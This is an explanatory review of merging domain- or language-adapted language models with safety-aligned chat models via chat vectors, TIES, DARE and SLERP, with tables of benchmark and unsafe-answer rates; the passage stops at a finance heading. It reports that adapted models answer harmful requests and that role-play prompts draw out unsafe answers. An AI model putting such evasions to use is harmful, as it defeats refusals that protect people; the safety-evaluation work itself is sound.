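# Merging domain-adapted language models with safety-aligned chat models

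## What is merged and how: checkpoints, weight differences and merge rules

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one by arithmetic on their parameters, with no further training. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. A merging program reads the source models' weight files, computes each new weight with a fixed formula and saves the result as a new model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts merging with ensembles, which run several models at once and pool their answers, whereas a merged model needs no more computing resources to run than one of its sources.

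Companies and research groups often train an openly available language model further on medical, financial or other specialist text. The resulting model usually handles its field better, but it often answers harmful requests that a general chat model would refuse. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) observe in *Arcee's MergeKit* that teaching it to refuse again takes human preference data on a scale that most teams cannot get. Merging it with a chat model that already refuses takes far fewer resources. MergeKit, the open-source library they describe, loads only the weights that each step needs and can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. However, specialist knowledge and refusals are stored in the same weights, so a merge formula that restores one can damage the other.

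### The three checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The merges in question involve three of them.

The base model is produced by pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer or decline requests. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is the base model in much of the early work.

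Developers make an aligned chat model by training the base model on example conversations. They commonly then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between pairs of answers to guide the training. Llama 2 chat, made this way from Llama 2, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

The domain checkpoint is the set of weights a model has after training on a specialist field. This training may be continual pretraining, which is further next-word prediction on text from the field, or fine-tuning on questions with example answers. For instance, Meditron-7B is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after continual pretraining on a medical corpus.

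Why a domain checkpoint lacks refusals depends on where its training began. If it began from the base model, it never learned to refuse, because medical articles contain no examples of an assistant declining a request. If it began from the chat model, the training shifts weights on which the refusals depend, and the specialist text does nothing to restore them. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a sign of this in Llama 2 chat. After further pretraining on Traditional Chinese, the model's completions of toxic prompts scored 0.11 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for a model that received the Chinese training first and then the weight changes from chat training. The order of the steps evidently mattered, though toxic wording is only a rough proxy for missing refusals.

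### Weight differences and the general formula

Subtracting the base model from each of its two descendants, weight by weight, isolates what each kind of training changed:

d = domain checkpoint − base model

c = aligned chat model − base model

The list d is the domain vector and c is the chat vector. Each has as many entries as the model has weights. Almost every merge in this literature is a version of one formula:

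merged model = base + a·d + b·c

The numbers a and b are the merge coefficients, and their relative size is the merge ratio. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 returns the domain checkpoint, while a = 0 and b = 1 returns the chat model.

Huang and colleagues add the chat vector to the further-trained model. Since the domain checkpoint equals base + d, the result is base + d + c, so a = b = 1 and both sets of changes apply at full strength. A linear merge takes a weighted average of the two models, a·(base + d) + b·(base + c), with a + b = 1. The base terms add up to one base model, so the result is again base + a·d + b·c, but raising a now lowers b by the same amount. An equal average applies each set of changes at half strength, which matters when comparing studies that add with studies that average.

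*Merge and Conquer* (2026) gives the base model its own weight in the linear merge. If the domain checkpoint has weight a, the chat model b and the base 1 − a − b, the result is the base plus a times the domain checkpoint's difference from the base and b times the chat model's difference from the base, for any a and b. Chat-vector addition is the case where a and b are both 1, which gives the base a weight of −1.

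Some merges start from the chat model and move part of the way towards the domain checkpoint. Written like that, the operation seems to add domain knowledge to an intact chat model. Substituting the definitions shows otherwise:

chat + k·(domain − chat)

= base + c + k·(d − c)

= base + k·d + (1 − k)·c

This is equivalent to a linear merge, and the chat vector shrinks as the domain share k grows. At k = 0.3 the model keeps 70 per cent of the chat vector, and at k = 0.8 it keeps only 20 per cent.

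The formula still holds if domain training began from the chat model, but the chat vector then stays at full strength for every k. Let e stand for the changes that domain training alone made. The domain checkpoint is then base + c + e, its domain vector is c + e, and the same calculation gives base + c + k·e. If such a model stops refusing, the changes in e are the cause, and lowering k reduces them.

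### Task arithmetic

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the general form of this subtraction, the task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the pretrained model it came from. To merge models, they add up the task vectors, multiply the sum by a scaling term λ and add the result to the pretrained weights. They choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data.

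Using a single λ for two vectors sets a = b = λ. This is chat-vector addition at λ = 1 and the equal average at λ = 0.5. The two coefficients can also differ. Ilharco and colleagues used separate coefficients in an experiment on product reviews because a larger weight on the sentiment vector gave better accuracy.

Merged models made by adding pairs of vectors from eight image-classification tasks kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate specialists. A model made by adding all eight vectors kept 91.2 per cent. Vectors from different tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

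A model with four weights is enough to show what the rules do. Let

d = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6)

c = (0.1, 0.5, −0.4, −0.2)

These values were chosen to keep the sums easy, and real changes are far smaller. Addition moves the base model by (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, −0.8), and the equal average moves it by half as much, (0.45, 0.2, −0.05, −0.4). Domain training raised the third weight by 0.3 and chat training lowered it by 0.4, so under both rules the two changes nearly cancel and the merged model keeps neither. This happens even though the two vectors are almost orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.04 (a cosine of 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction), because vectors that are nearly orthogonal as wholes can still conflict at single weights.

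### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed TIES-Merging, a rule for conflicts like the one at the third weight. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the procedure is as follows.

1. Trim. In each vector, keep a fixed percentage of the entries, those of largest absolute size, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving changes across the vectors. The sign of the sum is the elected sign, so the side with the greater total movement wins.
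3. Merge. For each weight, average only the surviving changes that carry the elected sign. Zeros do not count in the average.
4. Scale. Multiply the resulting vector by λ and add it to the base model.

The evidence for trimming is a test with eleven task-specific models, in which keeping only the largest 20 per cent of changes gave results comparable to keeping all of them. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend keeping 20 per cent and setting λ to 1 when there is no data for tuning. They observed sign conflicts even between two models, and more conflicts as the number of models rose.

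Keeping three of the four changes in each toy vector, at scale 1, gives this:

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| c after trimming | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | − |
| Merged change | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Weights 1 and 2 keep the full change from whichever model altered them strongly, whereas the equal average would have cut it by about half. At weight 3, the merge keeps the chat vector's change and drops the domain change. At weight 4, both changes go in the same direction, so the result is their mean.

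When one domain vector and one chat vector disagree on the sign of a weight's change, the larger change determines the sign in the election, which could weaken refusals. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, whereas continual pretraining can soon bring the changes to around 0.03. If the chat vector's changes are as small as those from fine-tuning and the domain vector comes from long pretraining, the domain vector will determine the sign at most of the contested weights. Trimming doesn't prevent this, because it ranks each vector's entries separately and doesn't rescale the entries it keeps. Unequal coefficients can offset the imbalance if the user applies them before the election.

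### DARE and DARE-TIES

Yu and colleagues introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), which prepares a vector of weight changes before another rule merges it. DARE sets each change to zero independently with probability p, called the drop rate, and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p.

Dividing the remaining changes by 1 − p preserves the expected value of each change, since a change x becomes x/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. A layer's output sums the contributions of many weights, so the random errors largely cancel and the layer behaves much as before. Yu and colleagues checked this on WizardMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. With 90 per cent of the changes removed, the internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without the rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68.

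Take p = 0.5 in the toy example, and suppose that the draw happens to keep weights 1 and 3 of d and weights 2 and 3 of c. After doubling, the vectors are

d → (1.6, 0, 0.6, 0)

c → (0, 1.0, −0.8, 0)

Adding them gives (1.6, 1.0, −0.2, 0). *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses the name DARE-Linear for this combination with task arithmetic, and DARE-TIES when the TIES steps follow the random drop. Here DARE-TIES, again keeping three entries per vector, trims only a zero, elects the minus sign at weight 3 and returns (1.6, 1.0, −0.8, 0). Both models had lowered weight 4, but the random drop removed both changes. That is serious damage in a model with four weights, but such accidents mostly even out over billions of weights.

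The random errors that DARE introduces even out only while the changes are small. If p is the fraction of changes dropped, DARE adds a variance of x²·p/(1 − p) to a single change x, so a change fifteen times as large brings 225 times the variance. Yu and colleagues found that this limited DARE's use on WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. The model's weights usually differed from Code Llama's by no more than 0.0002, but often differed from the original Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10 per cent of the changes from Llama 2 took the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to zero. Many domain checkpoints are also products of continual pretraining, so they carry the same risk, though most were trained on far less additional text than Code Llama.

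Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, specify the density, which is the share of changes kept, while Yu and colleagues specify the drop rate, which is the share dropped. Settings therefore need to be converted between the two papers, with a density of 0.1 equal to a drop rate of 0.9.

The extra steps in TIES and DARE-TIES do not always improve on task arithmetic. Yu and colleagues merged the 13-billion-parameter WizardLM, an instruction-following model, with WizardMath of the same size and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain task arithmetic scored 66.34, compared with 36.16 for DARE-TIES and 15.77 for TIES alone.

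### SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, comes from computer animation. Shoemake (1985), in *Animating rotation with quaternion curves*, needed smooth paths between rotations, which correspond to points on a sphere. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the formula for two points A and B separated by an angle θ, with t running from 0 to 1:

slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ]·A + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·B

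SLERP moves from A to B along the arc of a sphere, while ordinary interpolation follows a straight line. In model merging, A and B are the weights of two models, and the angle between them is calculated after scaling each to length one. Goddard and colleagues present SLERP as an extension of weight averaging and attribute its success to curved paths on which the loss (the model's error as measured in training) stays lower than on the straight line.

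SLERP differs more from a linear average as the angle between the two models' weights grows. At 90 degrees, the SLERP midpoint multiplies each model's weights by 0.707, while an average multiplies them by 0.5. At 10 degrees, the SLERP multiplier is 0.502. Training moves most weights only slightly, so two models trained from the same base tend to be at a small angle to each other, and SLERP between them is then nearly the same as a linear merge.

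Applying SLERP to d and c themselves, which the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit* lists as NuSLERP, gives a different result. The toy vectors are about 88 degrees apart, so the midpoint adds 0.69 of each and moves the base model by roughly (0.62, 0.28, −0.07, −0.55), between the results of averaging and addition.

### One medical pair under four rules

Goddard and colleagues applied four of these rules to one pair of models, Meditron-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. USMLE, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are medical question sets, and MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

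| Model | USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 35.90 | 35.45 | 73.40 | 46.37 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.40 | 24.07 | 71.40 | 33.06 |
| Linear merge | 39.10 | 36.65 | 75.60 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 36.91 | 75.60 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 32.27 | 75.60 | 45.03 |
| DARE-TIES | 36.37 | 27.56 | 72.20 | 41.17 |

The linear merge and SLERP give almost identical results, as expected from the small-angle argument, and each beats both parent models on every test in the table. DARE-TIES comes last among the merges, which fits the warning about continual pretraining. In Goddard and colleagues' own results, DARE-TIES scores two points lower than Meditron on USMLE, although they write that all the merged models outperform Meditron on the medical benchmarks.

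Meditron scored 24.07 on MedMCQA, where guessing would score about 25 because each question has four options. A model trained on a medical corpus presumably knows more medicine than that, and a likely explanation is that it had trouble with the question format. Some of the apparent gain in domain knowledge from a merge may therefore come from the chat model's ability to follow the question format.

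These 2024 results cover one pair of small models and one setting for each rule, so they do not establish which rule is best. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) ranks TIES and DARE-TIES above SLERP, and SLERP above the linear merge, but reports that a linear merge can beat DARE-TIES under some conditions. The linear merge did beat DARE-TIES on the Meditron pair. That comparison also included no safety test, so it does not show whether any of the four merged models refused harmful requests.

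### What two models need in common

Adding weights element by element requires two models with the same architecture, including the same number of layers and the same dimensions in each. Hidden units in the same position must also correspond, which the architecture doesn't guarantee because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units and rearranging the connecting weights to match gives a network that computes exactly the same function. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. If two teams train the same architecture from scratch, units in the same position have no particular relation, and averaging the two models produces a network that doesn't work. Models that descend from the same pretrained checkpoint keep its ordering.

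A shared ancestor also keeps the models near each other. Researchers speak of linear mode connectivity when the loss does not rise much anywhere on the straight line between two models. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint:

loss(average) − mean of the two losses ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change (it is unrelated to the L that counts layers), and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, so doubling the distance makes the guarantee four times weaker. Ueda and colleagues expect this distance to cause problems when merging continually pretrained models, which end up further from their base than fine-tuned models do. The bound guarantees little about refusals even when the distance is small, because it compares the merged model with the mean of its parents. If one parent refuses and the other complies, a merged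 model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies can satisfy the bound.

Differences in vocabulary can also prevent a merge. A model stores one row of weights, an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If domain training added tokens for Chinese characters or technical terms, the domain checkpoint has more rows than the chat model and the subtraction fails. By default, mergekit combines the vocabularies. A model that lacks a token receives the base model's row for it or, if only one model has the token, that model's row. In the second case, a linear merge averages two identical rows, so the new token keeps its domain-trained embedding. Without a tokenizer setting, an older version of mergekit cut the embedding tables down to the size of the smallest in the merge, which could discard the added tokens.

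The last requirement is a matching chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The chat model learned to refuse with that template, and the merged model may behave differently without it. The automatic setting in mergekit picks the most common template among the source models. Two source models may have different templates, leaving no majority, so it is safer to specify the chat model's template by name.

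### How the two scores arise

In a safety test, the tester gives the model a list of harmful prompts and passes its answers to a classifier, usually another language model, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate is the share labelled safe. If 940 of 1,000 answers are labelled safe, the safe-response rate is 94 per cent and the unsafe rate is 6 per cent.

Some classifiers score only the wording of the output, so they will pass polite instructions for making a poison. Others assess whether the answer itself is harmful. Ilharco and colleagues used a wording classifier, Detoxify, on 1,000 texts generated by GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic comments and subtracted the copy's task vector from the original, which reduced the share of toxic texts from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues used both kinds of classifier. They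 scored toxic language with Perspective API and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers were harmful in seven scenarios, including crime, physical harm and mental health.

A broken model can also have a high safe-response rate. For comparison, Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove toxicity from GPT-2 by training it to increase its error on toxic text. Toxic output fell to zero, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, so the model no longer produced usable language. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. Careful studies therefore add harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and count the false refusals.

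The domain score is usually accuracy on examination-style questions, like those given to Meditron, or an average over several kinds of task. For finance, Ueda and colleagues assembled 18 tasks from 8 existing datasets, covering sentiment in financial news, extraction of company names, questions in several languages and calculations from tables. An average over such different tasks can stay level while one skill improves and another collapses, so they also report results for each task. They compare each merged model with the average of its sources and, as a much harder test, with the best of them. For a merge meant to restore refusals, the corresponding standards are the chat model's safe-response rate and the domain checkpoint's accuracy, both measured with the same prompts and template.

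## Chat vectors in language-adapted Llama 2 and Qwen3 models

Huang and colleagues devised the chat vector in 2023 for models adapted to a new language. A language is a broader domain than medicine or finance, but it poses the same problem, since continual pretraining on Chinese text doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta did Llama 2's chat training mainly in English, and the team tested whether the chat vector from this training would make a model refuse such requests in Chinese.

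### Four training orders

The main experiments used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Huang and colleagues continued its pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, teaching materials, government reports and academic abstracts. For fine-tuning, they had GPT-4 write about 80,000 prompts with answers, and they added translation and summarisation examples from the news. They compared four orders of training:

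- continual pretraining, then fine-tuning, which is the usual recipe for a new language
- continual pretraining, then the chat vector
- continual pretraining, then fine-tuning, then the chat vector
- continual pretraining and fine-tuning of Llama 2 chat instead of the base model, with no vector added

The team added the vector at full strength. To measure general helpfulness, they had GPT-4 translate the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark and rate each model's answer out of ten by comparing it with GPT-4's own. The usual recipe scored 6.13, and starting from the chat model scored 6.46. Adding the vector right after continual pretraining, without any Chinese fine-tuning data, scored 7.03, and adding it after fine-tuning scored 7.37. The ranking was the same when the questions included a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message.

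The difference between 7.03 and 7.37 is weak evidence because it comes from only eighty questions and no human rated the answers. The vector's effect on the fine-tuned model is more convincing, at 1.24 points without a system prompt and 1.56 with one. The vector also seemed to restore the ability to use earlier turns of a conversation, which the fine-tuning examples could not teach because each was a single exchange. In a sample dialogue, the fine-tuned model with the vector recalled a phrase that the user had asked it to remember, while the model that began as Llama 2 chat did not.

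### Unsafe answers

SafetyPrompts is a Chinese collection of prompts for testing safety. Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each of seven scenarios and used GPT-3.5 to label the answers. The table below shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each scenario, so one answer accounts for half a percentage point.

| Training order | Insults | Unfairness | Crime | Physical harm | Mental health | Privacy | Ethics |
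|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Pretraining, vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Chat model, pretraining, fine-tuning | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut the rate of unsafe answers about insults from 66.0 to 7.5 per cent and about crime from 37.5 to 2.5 per cent. Averaged over the seven scenarios, the rate fell from 21.4 to 3.4 per cent. Even without the vector, the model rarely gave unsafe answers about physical harm and mental health, so those scenarios had little room for improvement.

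Starting from the chat model preserved much of its safety, but the average unsafe rate of 7.9 per cent was still more than twice that of the fine-tuned model with the vector. On crime, the rate was almost six times as high. In one example, when a user asked in Chinese where to get illegal drugs, the model that began as Llama 2 chat listed sources, while the fine-tuned model with the vector declined.

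Both routes include the chat vector at full strength, so the difference probably comes from where the Chinese training began. Training that starts from the chat model can reduce error on Chinese text by reversing some of the changes made by chat training, which the base model doesn't have. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tried to limit forgetting by freezing its first or last ten layers during the Chinese pretraining.

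The advantage over the chat-model route disappeared when Huang and colleagues ran 1,000 harder prompts, which use role play to try to draw out unsafe answers. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 46.6 per cent of them, and adding the vector lowered this to 32.1 per cent, about the same as the 31.3 per cent for the model that began as Llama 2 chat. The model with the vector but no fine-tuning did best, at 23.0 per cent. Fine-tuning had improved the scores on direct requests, so its effect evidently depends on the kind of prompt, and a low unsafe rate on direct requests does not reliably predict how a merged model responds to adversarial prompts.

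The toxicity test was much less sensitive. The models completed about 2,200 text openings, over half of them chosen as especially likely to provoke toxic language, and Perspective API scored the completions. Adding the vector lowered the continually pretrained model's average score from 0.16 to 0.07 in Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.08 in English. But the fine-tuned model without the vector scored almost as low in Chinese, at 0.09, even though it had given unsafe answers to two-thirds of the insult prompts.

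The SafetyPrompts results include no score for Llama 2 chat or for the continually pretrained model before the chat vector was added. Without the Llama 2 chat score, readers cannot tell how much of that model's refusal behaviour carried over to the merged model. The evaluation also did not count false refusals.

### Half the vector and answers in the wrong language

Huang and colleagues noticed that models with the chat vector added sometimes answered Chinese prompts in English. The problem was worst in Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a continually pretrained model from another team. They tried multiplying the vector by 0.5 for this model and for Chinese-Alpaca 13B, its fine-tuned version.

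| Model | Merge coefficient | Vicuna score | SafetyPrompts answers in Chinese (%) | Unsafe: insults (%) | Unsafe: crime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 17.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0 | 7.58 | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 1 | 7.86 | 48.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

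With the full chat vector, Chinese-LLaMA looked very safe, but only 20.9 per cent of its SafetyPrompts answers were in Chinese. GPT-3.5, which judged the answers, had instructions to assess safety but not language, so it counted a polite refusal in English as a success, even though that would be of little use to someone who reads only Chinese.

Halving the vector brought the answers back into Chinese but undid most of the safety. The share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 per cent, and the Vicuna score dropped by about two and a half points. Half a chat vector was evidently too weak to turn a text-continuation model into an assistant. Chinese-Alpaca, which was already an assistant that answered in Chinese, still did so with half the vector and kept its Vicuna score and low unsafe rates.

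The half-strength vector succeeded on an easy test, because Chinese-Alpaca gave few unsafe answers to begin with. The drop from 5.0 to 1.5 per cent on insults is seven fewer unsafe answers out of 200. The team did not try the half-strength vector on their own fine-tuned model, which started at 66.0 per cent. A weaker vector was not needed to keep that model answering in Chinese, since it gave every SafetyPrompts answer in Chinese with the vector at full strength.

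The best coefficient depends on the checkpoint. With a coefficient of 1 and no fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' own 13B model answered 62.6 per cent of SafetyPrompts in Chinese, three times the share for Chinese-LLaMA, although both descend from 13B models in the same family. A Korean 7B model answered all the Vicuna questions in Korean. Huang and colleagues tested no value between 0.5 and 1, and they left the choice of coefficient to later research.

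A developer can also scale down the language changes and keep the chat vector at full strength. *Enemray* (2026) does this for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. It trains a low-rank adapter, a compact set of weight changes, on a base model with about 42 million tokens of text, then multiplies those changes by 0.7 and adds them to the instruction-tuned model. The result is base + 0.7·d + c, where d is the language changes and c is the chat vector. The chat vector's coefficient is about 1.4 times that of the language changes, whereas in the half-strength test on Chinese-LLaMA it was half.

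### The evidence that knowledge survived

Huang and colleagues claim that the vector leaves the knowledge gained in continual pretraining largely intact. They cite scores on TMMLU+, a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese covering 66 subjects from primary school to professional level. The continually pretrained model scored 25.91 per cent, the model with the vector 26.93 and the fine-tuned model 27.30.

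These scores are barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model had shown almost no measurable knowledge before the merge, so the test could not have detected a loss. The knowledge test also used 7-billion-parameter models that the team trained later on different data, while the safety tests used 13-billion-parameter models. Therefore, no model in the study has both a safety score and a meaningful knowledge score.

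The evidence on language ability is better. On the English Vicuna questions, Llama 2 7B chat scored 7.91, the continually pretrained model with the vector scored 7.04, and the model that had Chinese fine-tuning instead of the vector scored 1.64. On the Chinese questions, the model with the vector scored 6.58 and the fine-tuned one 6.33. Adding the vector thus produced a model that could converse in both languages, though these scores are weak evidence of what it knew.

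### When the vocabularies differ

In most of these experiments, the chat vector was added to every layer. An exception was Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with continual pretraining on Traditional Chinese, whose vocabulary differs in size from that of Mistral's chat model. The mismatch affects the word embeddings and the output head, which scores each possible next token, so Huang and colleagues left out both layers and added the rest of the vector with a coefficient of 0.5.

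The merged model scored 7.77 on the Chinese Vicuna questions, compared with 7.34 for Breeze-Instruct, the chat version of the same model. The vector therefore worked without the two vocabulary layers, at least for general helpfulness. The team reported no full-strength result for Breeze and no safety score, so it is unknown how the coefficient affected the result or how the merge affected refusals. The other combinations they tried, which included vectors from two other Llama 2 chat models and the Korean model, also have only Vicuna scores.

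Developers add tokens to a model's vocabulary because text in a poorly covered language is split into many small pieces, which slows generation. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) tested chat vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models with expanded vocabularies. They added 10,000 tokens for each of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, and trained on up to 250,000 documents per language. The models with chat vectors kept the speed gained from the added tokens, but their task scores varied. Qwen2.5 with the vector solved 60 per cent of the school mathematics problems in Bengali, up from 23 per cent for the original chat model, while Llama 3.1's score rose from 30 to 31 per cent. On multiple-choice tests in the new languages, Llama 3.1 with the vector scored below both the original base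 and chat models.

Adding the vector improved the adapted base model's results on English tasks in only five of ten comparisons. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that this contrasts somewhat with the earlier claim that chat vectors reduce forgetting. However, they trained only the vocabulary layers and the top and bottom two layers, unlike the 2023 study, so their experiment doesn't isolate the vector as the cause.

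Their own method, ElChat, needs no base model. It trains the chat model directly on text in the new language, then uses SLERP to merge the result with the original chat model, leaving out the vocabulary layers. It then copies back the original rows for the chat template's special tokens. Without this step, the Llama 3.1 version's average on GSM8K fell from 58 to 37 per cent, so a few rows out of more than a hundred thousand can evidently affect behaviour a great deal. A merge that omits the vocabulary layers, as with Breeze, also omits any changes that chat training made to those rows.

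### CantoneseLLM v2

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They avoided the vocabulary problem by adding no tokens to the tokenizer. Their corpus had 784 million tokens, about a quarter as many as in the 2023 study, and only 5.4 per cent of it was Cantonese web text. Written Chinese made up a larger share, and 20.9 per cent was English text, included to limit forgetting.

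They trained two base models. Qwen3 8B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3 30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a small router network sends each token to a few of 128 parallel sub-networks, so only about 3 of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. They added a chat vector to each model at full strength. The vector for the 8B model came from the official Qwen3 8B chat model, which can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. The vector for the larger model came from Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking 2507, a reasoning model.

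HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests on Cantonese and Hong Kong, supplied the scores. It includes the original English MMLU.

| Model | MMLU | CantoMMLU | Cultural | Linguistic | Academic and professional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.08 | 76.68 | 57.94 | 39.50 | 81.61 | 67.36 |
| Merged 8B | 80.04 | 76.96 | 66.67 | 41.50 | 82.36 | 69.51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking 2507 | 86.65 | 82.52 | 68.65 | 57.00 | 86.70 | 76.30 |
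| Merged 30B-A3B | 80.71 | 80.26 | 70.24 | 55.00 | 85.59 | 74.36 |

The merged 8B model scored 2.15 points higher than its donor (a relative gain of 3.18 per cent), while the merged 30B-A3B model scored 1.94 points lower than its donor (a relative loss of 2.55 per cent).

About four-fifths of the 8B model's gain came from the cultural questions, where it scored 66.67, compared with 66.27 for the continually pretrained model before the merge. The two tests used different formats, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but both are well above the donor's 57.94. This is much better evidence than the TMMLU+ results that a model can keep its domain knowledge after a full chat vector is added.

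The larger model had less new knowledge to preserve, because continual pretraining had raised its average by only 0.78 points, compared with 2.05 for the 8B model. Most of its loss after the merge came from the English MMLU, where it scored 5.94 points below its donor. Cheng and colleagues report that the model had difficulty ending around 4 per cent of its answers there. If those answers would otherwise have been right as often as the donor's, they account for about 3.5 points of the gap, leaving about 2.5 points unexplained.

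As an explanation, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chat vector's router changes may send English tokens to experts that continual pretraining had altered with Chinese and Cantonese text. This is plausible because those changes fitted the original experts, not the retrained ones. The researchers did not test this, but they propose recording how often each expert handles English and Cantonese tokens before and after the merge. During continual pretraining, a software bug had also disabled the setting that spreads tokens across experts. The two merges differ in size and type of donor as well as architecture, so one poor result does not show that chat vectors work badly in mixture-of-experts models.

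Cheng and colleagues also observe that continual pretraining changed the total norm of the weights by less than 0.1 per cent in both models, and they take this as a sign that it modified the models only lightly. But the norm is the length of the vector formed by all the weights, and it can stay almost constant while individual weights change a good deal. The small figure is therefore weak evidence that the merge was easy.

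The donor's language also carried over to these merged models, an effect that multiple-choice scores do not show. When asked to use Hong Kong Cantonese, the merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did, and then gave its final answer in Cantonese. Simplified characters appeared in its reasoning on seven of eight test prompts. The merged 30B-A3B model began its reasoning in Cantonese but drifted towards wording that Cantonese shares with Mandarin.

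Correcting it took three further stages of training. The first, fine-tuning on a mixture that included translated Cantonese reasoning, lowered the 8B model's score by 20.52 points and the larger model's by 12.46. Preference training and then reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. The final models reason in Cantonese and reach 62.80 and 73.16 in benchmark accuracy, still below the merged checkpoints.

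### Refusals in the new language

Cheng and colleagues say the merge supplies alignment as well as instruction following, but none of their evaluations measures refusals. Models answer HKCanto-Eval questions by giving a letter, and the additional test prompts check features such as language, script, format and reasoning length. The study includes the kind of credible knowledge test that was missing from the 2023 work, but it has no safety test as that work did.

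The donor's own refusals cannot replace such a test, because they may be unreliable in the target language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusals in three instruction-tuned models across 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in languages with plentiful training data and 43.9 per cent in languages with little. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models often represent a request as harmful internally but do not refuse it.

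Yamaguchi and colleagues found a related weakness in the donor chat models. Two of their three safety tests checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones, not whether it refuses requests. The original chat models did worst on translated versions of these tests, and merging a language-adapted model back towards its chat model lowered the adapted model's score. A safety test of the merged Qwen3 models would therefore need to give harmful requests in Cantonese to both the donors and the merged models.

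## Finance models given a chat vector or merged with their parent

Three teams that merged finance models in 2024 and 2025 measured financial knowledge, calculation and answer quality. As with CantoneseLLM v2, none of them tested a merged model on a set of harmful requests. The available safe-response rate for a finance merge comes from MergeAlign, a method that adds domain and chat vectors.

### A Japanese finance model and a nearly silent chat model

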